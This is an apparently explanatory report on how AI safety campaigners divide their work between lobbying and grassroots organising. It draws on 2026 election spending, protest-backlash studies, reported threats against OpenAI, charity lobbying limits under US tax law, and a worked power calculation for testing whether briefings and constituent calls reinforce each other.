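Revanur argued that money works best when voters aren't paying attention, citing the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, in 2024. If she is right, the AI industry's money should have done worse in 2026 because more voters cared about AI.

The win counts do not fit this pattern. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, and Miller and colleagues report that it "spent big and lost even bigger". Crypto does not appear among the 16 issues in Pew's survey, so it was hardly a leading concern for voters. Yet Leading the Future, which worked on a much more prominent issue, won 85% of its races. If win counts measured influence, the industry with the less salient issue would have had less of it.

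The national mood may better explain the change in Fairshake's fortunes. In 2024 its network spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and he lost in a good year for Republicans. Brown won back a Senate seat in 2026, a good year for Democrats. But he also made data centres a central part of his campaign, and CBS's exit poll found that opponents of local data centres favoured him, so his victory fits both explanations.

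Politicians' positions are a better test of Revanur's argument than their election results, because donors care more about getting favourable laws than about who holds office. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor. He later endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails to make AI development careful and transparent. Panetta stayed closer to the network's position by stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

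Three politicians are too few to prove much, and Leading the Future's spending may still achieve its aim. As NDTV Profit points out, stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A senator grateful for the group's support can help the AI industry without defending it in public, by quietly asking for changes in committee or by withholding one of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. Public attention makes such favours riskier, but few voters follow committee negotiations, even on issues they care about.

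### What politicians have done so far

Public anger changed some positions before anyone voted. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, criticised his pause as "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and won. Abbott's reversal shows that voters can push a hostile politician into a public commitment, but someone has to check whether the politician keeps it.

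Since the election, most of the winners have offered statements. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, promised to regulate AI chatbots and demand federal standards for transparency and accountability. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence, called on the new Democratic majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Representative Lori Trahan has taken the most specific step, a revised outline for a federal law that would let states keep stricter rules.

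Wiener, Rutinel and the other new members cannot vote on any of this until the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will then have to choose which of the public's concerns to act on. A national limit on data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for since the ballot measures passed, would respond to the most visible anger. Tests for frontier models have majority support in polls but no comparable record in elections.

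## How each strategy can damage the other

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its members will hear about AI safety from protesters, lobbyists and donors. Legislators and voters do not always tell these groups apart, so one group's mistake can make them stop listening to another. Most of the research on this problem is about animal rights and climate campaigns.

### What radical tactics do to moderate groups

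A movement's most extreme groups, known as its radical flank, might help moderate groups by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims but kept the description of the second group the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held marches and teach-ins, or it blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw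 stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment, which used a wider scale. Both gains equal about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

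The first group's aims mattered much less than its tactics. A demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year, for example, did not measurably raise support for the moderate climate group. This gives campaigners little reason to hope that asking for a pause will make licensing look modest.

The design also favoured a positive result because participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Simpson and colleagues warn that people might stop distinguishing between the groups if more time passed, or if opponents persuaded the public that they were the same.

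*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

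A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and could have caused that rise, so the researchers checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They had, but the link was weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support, according to Social Change Lab, which ran the survey. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so on a simple reading, awareness of the protests explains about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

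Disruptive protesters usually lose support themselves. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Largely regardless of their own politics, participants supported movements that blocked highways or vandalised property less than movements with milder tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. But the same tactics can attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which is the dilemma in the title.

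A group that uses radical tactics can lose much more support than moderates gain. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, the radical group lost 0.95 points of support, about half a standard deviation and four times what the moderate group gained. Activists may not expect to lose support. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey in which all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they tended to believe that such tactics would win the public over.

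The largest experiment is also the least favourable to radical groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a survey experiment with 8,001 French people, who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The researchers found no benefit for a moderate group.

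| Study | Design | Effect on a moderate group | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Two experiments, 2,772 people | Support up by about 0.14 standard deviations | None detected |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Survey before and after a real protest, 1,415 people | Support up by 2.6 percentage points, partly for other reasons | No clear link with awareness of the protesters |
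| *The activist's dilemma* | Six experiments, 3,399 people | Not tested | Support down in five of six |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | One experiment, 8,001 people | None found | Support for climate policies down |

The studies' findings differ most on harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further experiments in which extreme protesters lost support for their own group but did no detectable harm to the wider climate cause. People who already hold firm views on climate change may not revise them because of one protest. Views on AI are less settled, so a bad first impression could do more damage.

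Opinion polls can also miss the benefits of attention. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular and, by the group's own account, failed. Social Change Lab credits the blockades with raising the profile of home insulation enough for moderate groups to win real policy changes. This is only one case, and a group already struggling to explain superintelligence might draw attention only to the disruption it causes.

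### Threats and violence at OpenAI

Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that the public would see AI safety groups this way, because few people outside the field know who disagrees with whom and the groups are likely to share funders.

The separation does look thin from outside. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and a newspaper reader has no reason to know that they split over whether to break the law. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which also runs its own campaigns.

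In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026, and the threat remains an allegation. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and Stop AI later said it had removed both founders from the group in 2025.

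On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was injured. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report, the authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, less than an hour later, and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes, citing writings that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives.

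He pleaded not guilty in May (ABC Color, *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2026). His lawyer said he had been in an "acute mental health crisis" and called the incident "a property crime, at best" (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*, 2026). A judge set the date of his preliminary hearing on July 8 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police also arrested two people after a shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire, though it was unclear whether they had targeted him (Fortune, 2026).

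Moreno-Gama had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages on its Discord server over about two years, and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the group told him it would, he stopped posting. Banning violent talk can keep it out of a forum, but a group has little influence over someone who then leaves.

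Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's spokesperson also condemned violence, but said the company welcomed "a good faith debate" and did not blame the campaign groups. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the groups' rhetoric. She told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence, and asked how long those "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility.

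If Weiss-Blatt is right, the problem extends well beyond protesters. ControlAI opens its private briefings with a public statement about extinction that the heads of AI companies signed. Softer protest slogans would not stop that warning from circulating, and people who believe it have a strong reason to repeat it. But campaigners can choose how they present the danger. A speaker who says that catastrophe is certain and close, and gives the audience nothing to do about it, takes a greater risk with a desperate listener than one who ends by suggesting a petition or a meeting.

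PauseAI similarly argues in its own defence that without peaceful organisations, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. The suspect had found two organised groups and, if the charges are true, turned to violence anyway, but one case cannot show whether movements prevent more violence than they inspire.

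The attack did not obviously set the movement back. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply later in 2026, and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that September. But both followed the Hugging Face hack, which could have hidden a smaller loss of trust from the attack.

### Funded campaigns and the charge of astroturfing

A legislator who receives 200 calls about AI cares mainly about what the constituents who didn't call think. If the callers acted on their own, thousands of others in the district probably feel the same way. The calls are weaker evidence of local opinion if a campaign recruited and scripted the callers, because they then mostly reflect the campaign's efforts.

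Leicht's argument about astroturfing rests on this difference. He writes that politicians are chasing the wider mood that anti-AI voters seem to reveal, not "the juicy 5,000 votes in the anti-AI movement". Once people learn that safety donors pay for organising, politicians may discount concern that would have existed without the paid organising. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were already tracking the field's money and dismissing advice they could link to its major funders.

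Humans First started with help and money from the Center for AI Safety. Townhall, a conservative outlet, soon accused a "hidden left-wing network" of powering conservative opposition to data centres. Much as Leicht predicted, an opponent could discuss the group's funders instead of what its supporters wanted.

The accusation does not show that those supporters are insincere. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, came from the Tea Party, and conservative voters had their own reasons to dislike data centres. In the November 2026 exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a new one nearby. A donor who pays for an office and a website cannot easily create such widespread opposition. A fairer question is whether Humans First's members choose its demands and would keep working if the original money stopped.

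Organisers also need money. The British abolitionists had to pay for speaking tours, and even volunteers need rooms, leaflets and training. In the American experiments on constituents' emails and calls, organised campaigns prompted the contact, but legislators still changed their votes. Legislators may have cared more about whether the constituents were sincere than about who had prompted them. They may also not have known about the organising, in which case Leicht's warning would still apply to a campaign that journalists exposed.

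Campaign groups can protect themselves against charges of astroturfing by naming their funders, since astroturfing means hiding who is behind a campaign. They can still be criticized for taking the money, but nobody can reveal it as a secret. Pull The Plug is more vulnerable because it says only that it has an anonymous funder in the AI industry. Critics can guess at the donor's identity and motives, and the group cannot answer without breaking its promise of anonymity.

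### Whether AI becomes one party's cause

Felix de Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, used to work in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that campaigners must prevent this from happening to AI "at all costs". A lobbyist can brief both parties quietly, but a mass movement needs allies, slogans and speakers that voters often associate with one side.

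Protests can also widen existing divisions. In the Just Stop Oil survey, people who were more aware of the group held more favourable views of climate policy if they already identified with Friends of the Earth, and less favourable views if they did not. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with one another, but when they looked at how each person's views changed after the M25 protests, it was weak enough to be due to chance.

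Attitudes to data centres have not split neatly by party so far. Republican candidates' posts about them in 2026 were even more negative than Democrats', but opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. Voters in both parties may therefore share a worry but come to trust only one party to deal with it, as they often do with the cost of health care. This is only an early warning for safety campaigners, because none of the evidence covers what each party's voters think about rules for the most capable models.

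A reader responding to an article in Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement would never influence a right-wing administration, and that campaigners should explain AI risk to conservatives in terms of their own priorities. One way to do this is to build separate groups for each side, as Humans First initially tried with its left and right wings and as Public First does with its two election committees. Each group can then speak convincingly to its own voters, which helps protect against polarisation. But if the groups share a founder or a donor, separating them makes accusations of astroturfing easier to believe.

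Bipartisan support also limits what campaigners can ask for. Senators would have to accept far more to support a ban on superintelligence than they did to defeat the federal moratorium in defence of states' rights. The ban's sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, are both on the left. If campaigners had waited for Republican sponsors, they would have had no bill to organise around, but supporting this one may make it harder to recruit Republicans later.

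### When other concerns take over

Movement drift happens when members care more about other concerns than about the movement's original aim. Leicht expects a safety movement to turn into "an everything bagel of populist commitments", because most members would join out of anger at technology companies, fears about jobs or environmental worries. He points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people around one demand. He argues that the campaign could not transfer its supporters to another issue after it won the referendum.

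The same example suggests how to prevent drift. The Leave campaign's supporters had many motives but did not need to agree on them, because they all wanted the same result. De Simone says PauseAI US similarly welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement can contain shareholders, protesters and election campaigners because they all want to limit warming. She wondered whether groups concerned with AI could ever agree on a comparable goal.

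Opposition to data centres can support rules on frontier models by bringing people to meetings where they can hear about other dangers, and by showing politicians that they can safely criticise the AI industry. The clearest case in Congress is Sanders, who backed a halt to data centre construction in March 2026 and a ban on superintelligence six months later. The first demand did not displace the second, but Sanders had the staff and the interest to pursue both, which most legislators lack.

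Displacement is more likely when policymakers have little time. If Jason Green-Lowe's estimate of congressional aides' time is right, one meeting about water permits could take up all the time an aide has for AI that year. A governor who stops approving data centres can also claim to have acted on AI without considering AI safety. Minh Nguyen, the former climate activist, says the two sides disagree about facts as well as priorities, and gives the water use of data centres as an example.

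Campaigns about jobs could drift in the same way. A union might drop its objections to a new system in return for retraining money or a promise of no layoffs. That would be good for its members but would leave the system as dangerous as before. Safety campaigners could reasonably work with the union on testing and incident reporting, but they should not assume that it will also help them campaign for a pause. A written agreement on a specific bill would protect them better than a general alliance "against AI".

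### How insiders can weaken public campaigns

Working inside institutions can also damage public campaigns. Safety researchers at AI companies have secured substantial computing power for research on keeping models under control, according to Transformer. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company uses such work as proof of good conduct. Protests look unnecessary to voters who hear that experts are already dealing with the problem.

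De Simone thinks campaigners should learn from the climate movement's experience with the oil industry and stop trusting AI companies or letting them set the terms of debate. He complains that some people in AI safety divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race. A researcher who depends on a company for a salary or for access to its models has a reason to see it as one of the "good guys".

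Leaving also has a drawback, since a company without safety staff would still build its models but have fewer people able to notice a fault. Insiders can also give public campaigns evidence that protesters could not obtain. PauseAI's best week for new volunteers followed a warning from Jacob Coxon, which was persuasive largely because he had worked at Anthropic. But he resigned before giving it, and researchers who stay may find it harder to speak as frankly.

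Insiders can also weaken a public campaign by celebrating too soon. Voluntary promises, such as the companies' own scaling policies or the White House accord of September 2026, let a politician tell worried constituents that somebody has dealt with the problem. The announcement fits in a headline, but explaining why an unenforceable promise is not enough takes much longer. A lobbyist who helped negotiate the promise will often want to praise it, partly to stay on good terms with the people who made it.

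The terms of a compromise can remove options that public campaigners would have used. SB 53, for example, bans local rules for frontier models, and local votes are where opponents of data centres have been most successful. Few towns were likely to write rules for frontier AI, and a patchwork of local laws might have worked badly, so the sponsors probably made a sensible trade. Still, a handful of negotiators gave up an option that grassroots campaigners might have wanted, and most of those campaigners had no part in the decision.

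Insiders reply that refusing a weak law can leave people with none. Illinois passed a requirement for outside audits less than a year after California dropped one, so a compromise need not end a campaign. Negotiators can reduce the damage by saying publicly, on the day a law passes, what it leaves out. This gives protesters their next demand and makes it harder for a governor to declare the subject closed, though it may irritate a governor whose help the negotiators will need next time.

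### Dependence on wealthy donors

Public First's nonprofit arm got half of its money from Anthropic, though not for use in elections. Public First campaigns for transparency rules for frontier AI developers, and Anthropic had already supported such rules in California. Public First does not campaign for a pause in AI development, which would stop Anthropic's main work.

None of this shows that Anthropic bought Public First's positions, since it may have funded people who already agreed with it. Leading the Future had even more to spend, so refusing Anthropic's money could have left supporters of regulation badly outmatched. But the gift makes it easy for opponents to argue that safety laws are one company's plan to burden its rivals. PauseAI volunteers may have to answer that accusation, although they received none of the money and want Anthropic to stop developing frontier AI too.

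Large donations can also put off people who agree with the policy. Another reader of Transformer warned that putting super PAC money into contested primaries alienates potential allies, who dislike undisclosed money in politics whatever its purpose. This is one person's opinion, but the difficulty is real for a movement that says a few rich technology executives have too much power. Alex McCoy, formerly of Humans First, wanted to build a coalition around that complaint.

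Donors also influence which groups exist. Most of the field's large funders declined to support Green-Lowe's lobbying group, and it closed. To protect lobbyists and researchers from guilt by association, Leicht advises funders to distance themselves clearly from movement-building and urges credible organisations not to take part in it publicly. This advice could make the association more damaging. Leicht has conceded that a public movement will probably grow whether or not safety donors fund it. PauseAI vets its volunteers, controls its messages and moderates its forum, all of which takes staff or trained volunteers. A movement without the money for this work would find it harder to notice a dangerous member, and lobbyists would still have to answer for what that person did.

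## How to divide the work between public and institutional campaigns

How a campaign should split a fixed budget between lobbyists and organisers depends on the decision it hopes to influence. Thousands of phone calls would do little to fix the wording of a clause on computing thresholds, and a few private briefings are unlikely to win a ban on superintelligence if the whole AI industry opposes it.

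### When each route fits best

None of the existing field experiments compared briefings with public pressure on the same bill, so this table is based mainly on individual campaigns and reasoning about them.

| Condition | Institutional work fits better when | Public work fits better when |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few officials or regulators decide | Many elected legislators decide, or voters do so in a ballot measure |
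| How technical the demand is | It depends on definitions, thresholds or budgets | Supporters can state it in a sentence and see whether they got it |
| How soon the decision comes | It is weeks away and the campaign has no local network | It is a year or more away, or a network already exists |
| How salient the issue is | Few voters are following it, so a legislator can agree quietly | Many voters care but legislators have not acted |
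| How strong the opposition is | Opponents are weak, divided or willing to bargain | Opponents are united and have more money and access |

Executives at AI companies do not answer to voters, but 80,000 Hours points out that they care about their employees, investors and customers. Campaigners can therefore put pressure on a company through any of these groups.

A tight deadline matters less to a group with a large network. In 2025, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which is about 40 years old, got 1,152 British councillors to sign a pledge in about two months, according to lgonza and a co-author. It used an online form and its existing activists while the war in Gaza was constantly in the news. A new AI group could not organise that quickly, however popular its cause.

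Low salience can help either side. An obscure issue may suit a safety lobbyist, but it suits the industry's lobbyists just as well.

The conditions often favour different approaches. A law requiring outside audits of AI models is technical, which favours lobbying, but rich companies may oppose it, which favours public pressure. Campaigners could ask the public to support the principle that companies should not check their own work, and leave lobbyists to negotiate who may serve as an auditor. If a hostile vote is three weeks away and the campaign has no local network, its best option may be to ask a friendly legislator for a delay.

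### Where the next dollar adds most

A group should spend its next dollar where it has the highest marginal value, meaning where it adds the most, even if another route works better on average. Suppose the first $100,000 that a group spends on lobbying wins eight votes for a bill, the next $100,000 wins two, and the first $100,000 spent on organising wins four. The first $100,000 wins twice as many votes through lobbying as through organising, but a group that has already spent that much on lobbying should put its next $100,000 into organising, because that would win four more votes instead of two.

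Returns fall like this when lobbyists meet the most sympathetic legislators first. But returns can also rise for a while. ControlAI found its first ten or so British supporters the hardest to recruit, so a donor who judged the campaign by its early months would have underestimated it.

ControlAI's work abroad shows how hard it is to predict what one more employee would add. According to figures from lgonza and a co-author, each of its British advisers held roughly three meetings a month, while one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 11 a month. This difference may not mean that the next adviser should go to Canada, because the British staff were also working on legislation, the Canadian campaign may have used methods already developed in Britain, and a meeting does not guarantee a supporter.

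A bill also has to survive every stage, which often makes the weakest stage the most valuable one to improve. With a dozen hurdles to clear and a 90% chance of clearing each one, a bill would become law only 28% of the time. Now take a simpler case, a bill with a 90% chance of finding a strong sponsor, a 60% chance of then passing the legislature and a 30% chance of then getting the governor's signature. Its overall chance is:

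*0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16%*

Increasing the chance of finding a sponsor by ten percentage points would raise the bill's chance of becoming law to 18%. Increasing the chance that the governor signs by the same amount would raise it to almost 22%, so if both improvements cost the same, the campaign should work on the governor. California's SB 1047 had a sponsor and won a majority, but the governor vetoed it, so more calls to friendly legislators would probably have helped little.

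Sometimes the weak point is the connection between the public and institutional campaigns. Greenpeace UK's Climate Vote campaign knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. A campaign in that position would influence legislators more by helping its supporters write to them than by canvassing again.

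In the survey, AI safety leaders called advocacy the field's most under-resourced area. 80,000 Hours counts both lobbying and grassroots organising as advocacy, so the result does not show which of the two to choose.

### One imagined state bill

A hypothetical bill would require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors before they release their most powerful models. The legislature meets from January to June, and the campaign begins a year before the bill is introduced. Four groups take part: an educational charity, a network of local organisers, a coalition of unions and parents' groups, and a small lobbying organisation.

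During the first six months, the educators give talks in libraries and union halls and publish a plain guide to auditing. The lobbyists tell the organisers which committees are likely to hear the bill, and the organisers recruit volunteers at the talks, mainly in the districts of legislators on those committees. The organisers also give the educators a list of questions people keep asking. The coalition partners ask their own members what they want from an AI law, while the lobbyists look for a sponsor and find out what the governor would refuse to sign.

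The educators should have their own staff and control what they publish. In *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists* (Qureshi, 2026), Revanur warns that people who practise persuasion tend to lose the habit of careful analysis, and vice versa. A separate educational group can check the lobbyists' claims without needing to win the vote.

In the six months before the bill is introduced, the lobbyists draft it with the sponsor's office. Each coalition partner reads the draft and lists the provisions it cannot give up. A union might insist on whistleblower protections, for example. The organisers find constituents willing to testify. The educators pay for a poll of each district and publish all the results, including the unfavourable ones, so the lobbyists can show legislators what their voters think.

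The partners keep their own names, funders and spokespeople, and should come from both parties. The Conservative Environment Network once included more than 130 British MPs, but that number fell to 49 after the 2024 election because the network had organised within only one party.

The bill then goes to a committee of 11, with five members in favour, three opposed and three undecided. The lobbyists tell the organisers who the undecided members are and when the hearing is. In the week before it, volunteers in those three districts call the members' offices and explain their concerns in their own words. The union and the parents testify, while the educators answer technical questions. The callers also pass back what they hear, so if a legislator's aide mentions a worried local start-up, the lobbyists can offer an exemption for small developers.

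At this stage, protest groups that want a full pause hold their own events with their own staff and money. The lobbyists should not direct these groups or promise legislators to keep them quiet, because either would make the lobbyists answerable for groups they do not control.

Before the full legislature votes, the industry offers to drop its opposition if the audits are delayed by three years. The lobbyists have to negotiate partly in confidence, so they cannot show every draft to hundreds of volunteers, but they can check the partners' written lists to see which concessions need a partner's agreement. Once the amendment is public, the educators explain what it changes and the organisers ask their members whether they still support the bill. Any super PAC that backs the bill's supporters stays out of these talks, and the lobbyists never suggest that a vote could bring a donation.

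The bill passes in June and goes to the governor. With only one decision left, the most useful people are those the governor already trusts, perhaps the union's leaders. The lobbyists answer the governor's lawyers, the educators brief journalists, and the organisers collect letters from across the state.

The lobbyists should also advise the organisers on whether a large rally would help. Newsom said that SB 1047 "created its own weather system", but still vetoed it. If the governor signs the audit bill, the lobbyists can offer thanks on the same day that a protest group calls the law too weak, because the two groups have never claimed to speak for each other.

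### What American charities may spend

The educational charity in this example would have to obey federal limits on lobbying. Under US tax law, most charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, which may do some lobbying but may not take part in election campaigns (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, 2022). By default, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase Congress never defined. MultiState, a government relations firm, cites a 1955 court ruling that 5% of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial.

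A charity can choose a clearer spending limit by filing the one-page Form 5768. Lawyers call this choice the 501(h) election, which has nothing to do with voting. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the federal tax agency's guide, says that churches and private foundations cannot make it. Other charities may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends $1 million a year, the limit is:

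*(20% × $500,000) + (15% × $500,000) = $175,000*

Grassroots lobbying has a lower limit within that total. The Internal Revenue Code sets it at a quarter of the overall amount, and Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same share in a guide from June:

*25% × $175,000 = $43,750*

The charity could spend the whole $175,000 on direct lobbying, or $131,250 if it also used its full grassroots allowance. The law therefore lets charities spend much more on lobbying legislators directly than on appealing to the public about a bill.

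A charity that exceeds its limit pays a tax of 25% of the excess, so this charity would owe $10,000 if it spent $215,000 on direct lobbying. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a charity loses its tax exemption if its average lobbying spending over four years is more than 150% of either limit. Two charities share a single limit if one controls the other's decisions on legislation, so a charity cannot get a second limit by setting up a subsidiary.

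Much public education does not count towards these limits. The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, generally treat a message to the public as grassroots lobbying only if it does all of the following:

- refers to specific legislation
- takes a view on that legislation
- encourages people to act on it, for example by giving a legislator's phone number or naming an undecided member

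A library talk on jobs, children and loss of control does not count as lobbying if the speaker mentions no bill. A newsletter can praise the audit bill without counting as lobbying if it does not encourage readers to act. A study can even recommend passing the bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly and does not tell readers to contact legislators. Technical advice to a committee does not count if the committee asked for it in writing.

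The regulations also don't count attempts to influence regulators' rules as lobbying, because those rules are not legislation. Campaigning on a ballot measure counts as direct lobbying, since the voters are acting as the legislature. A charity that asks residents to vote against a data centre can therefore use its larger limit for direct lobbying. A campaign for a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as lobbying once the president's representative begins negotiating it.

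Spending on educational material can later count as lobbying. If the charity publishes a one-sided report in favour of the audit bill, then mails it out with a request to phone legislators, it may have to count what it spent on the report in the six months before that mailing. This doesn't apply if it had already distributed the report at least as widely without the request. A paid television, radio, billboard or newspaper advertisement can count as lobbying even if it doesn't ask anyone to act, provided it supports a well-known bill by name in the two weeks before a vote. The regulations also count letters that ask the public to urge the president to back a bill, so asking the public to write to a governor would probably count too.

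Volunteers help a charity stay within its lobbying limits because their unpaid time and the expenses they cover themselves do not count. The charity must still count what it spends on recruiting and training them to collect signatures for a bill. Staff who both teach and lobby create more paperwork, because the charity must record the share of their pay that goes to lobbying (Tax Notes, *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures*).

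Groups that want to lobby more can set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. The lobbying organisation in the imagined campaign would probably also be a 501(c)(4).

Coalitions like this could face new restrictions. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to tax large charities that accept foreign gifts and then donate to a 501(c)(4). GCN's *Four Bills, One Direction* called the bill unlikely to pass in that Congress, but warned that a single foreign gift could keep a charity out of a lobbying coalition.

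### Testing whether the routes reinforce each other

People who favour using both routes often claim that each makes the other more effective. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing 400 state legislators into four groups of 100. One group would get a briefing on a bill, another calls from constituents, a third both, and the last neither. They would then count how many in each group supported the bill.

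The simplest result is the main effect of a briefing, which compares the 200 legislators assigned a briefing with the 200 who were not. The claim about reinforcement concerns the interaction, which is the difference between what a briefing adds with calls and what it adds without them. In this invented example, about 35% of all the legislators support the bill:

| | No briefing | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
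| No calls | 24% | 28% |
| Calls | 28% | 59% |

A briefing adds 4 percentage points without calls and 31 points with them, so the interaction is 27 points. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect a much smaller interaction.

The reason is chance variation. If 35% of legislators support a bill, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers, written σ, is √(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.477. The likely error in an estimate, which statisticians call its standard error, depends on how many legislators are in each group. The main effect compares two groups of 200:

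*√(σ²/200 + σ²/200) = 0.1σ = 4.8 percentage points*

The interaction uses four groups of 100, and each adds its own error:

*√(σ²/100 + σ²/100 + σ²/100 + σ²/100) = 0.2σ = 9.5 percentage points*

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Here, that is 13.4 points for a main effect and 26.7 for an interaction. Even if constituents' calls were as effective as those in Michigan, which added about 12 points, their effect would fall slightly short of 13.4 points.

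Real interactions are often modest, according to the journal article *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*. Gelman suggests assuming that an interaction is half the size of the main effect. Detecting one that small takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect. If the main effect requires 400 state legislators, the interaction requires 6,400 of the roughly 7,300 in the United States. With only 400, the experiment would have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and a significant result would on average exaggerate its size more than threefold.

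A larger interaction would require fewer legislators to detect. If briefings had no effect without calls, the interaction would be twice the main effect, and the same 400 legislators would be enough to detect either. The experiment could therefore test the strong claim that briefings need public pressure to work, provided that briefings and calls together had a very large effect.

Some legislators would refuse a briefing, but the researchers should still count them in the group they were assigned to, because those who accept may already be sympathetic. If half refused, a briefing that raised support by 20 points among those who attended would raise it by only 10 points across the group, which is too small to detect reliably. Legislators talk to one another, so a briefing could also influence colleagues who weren't assigned one. Spreading the experiment across several states would reduce this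 spillover.

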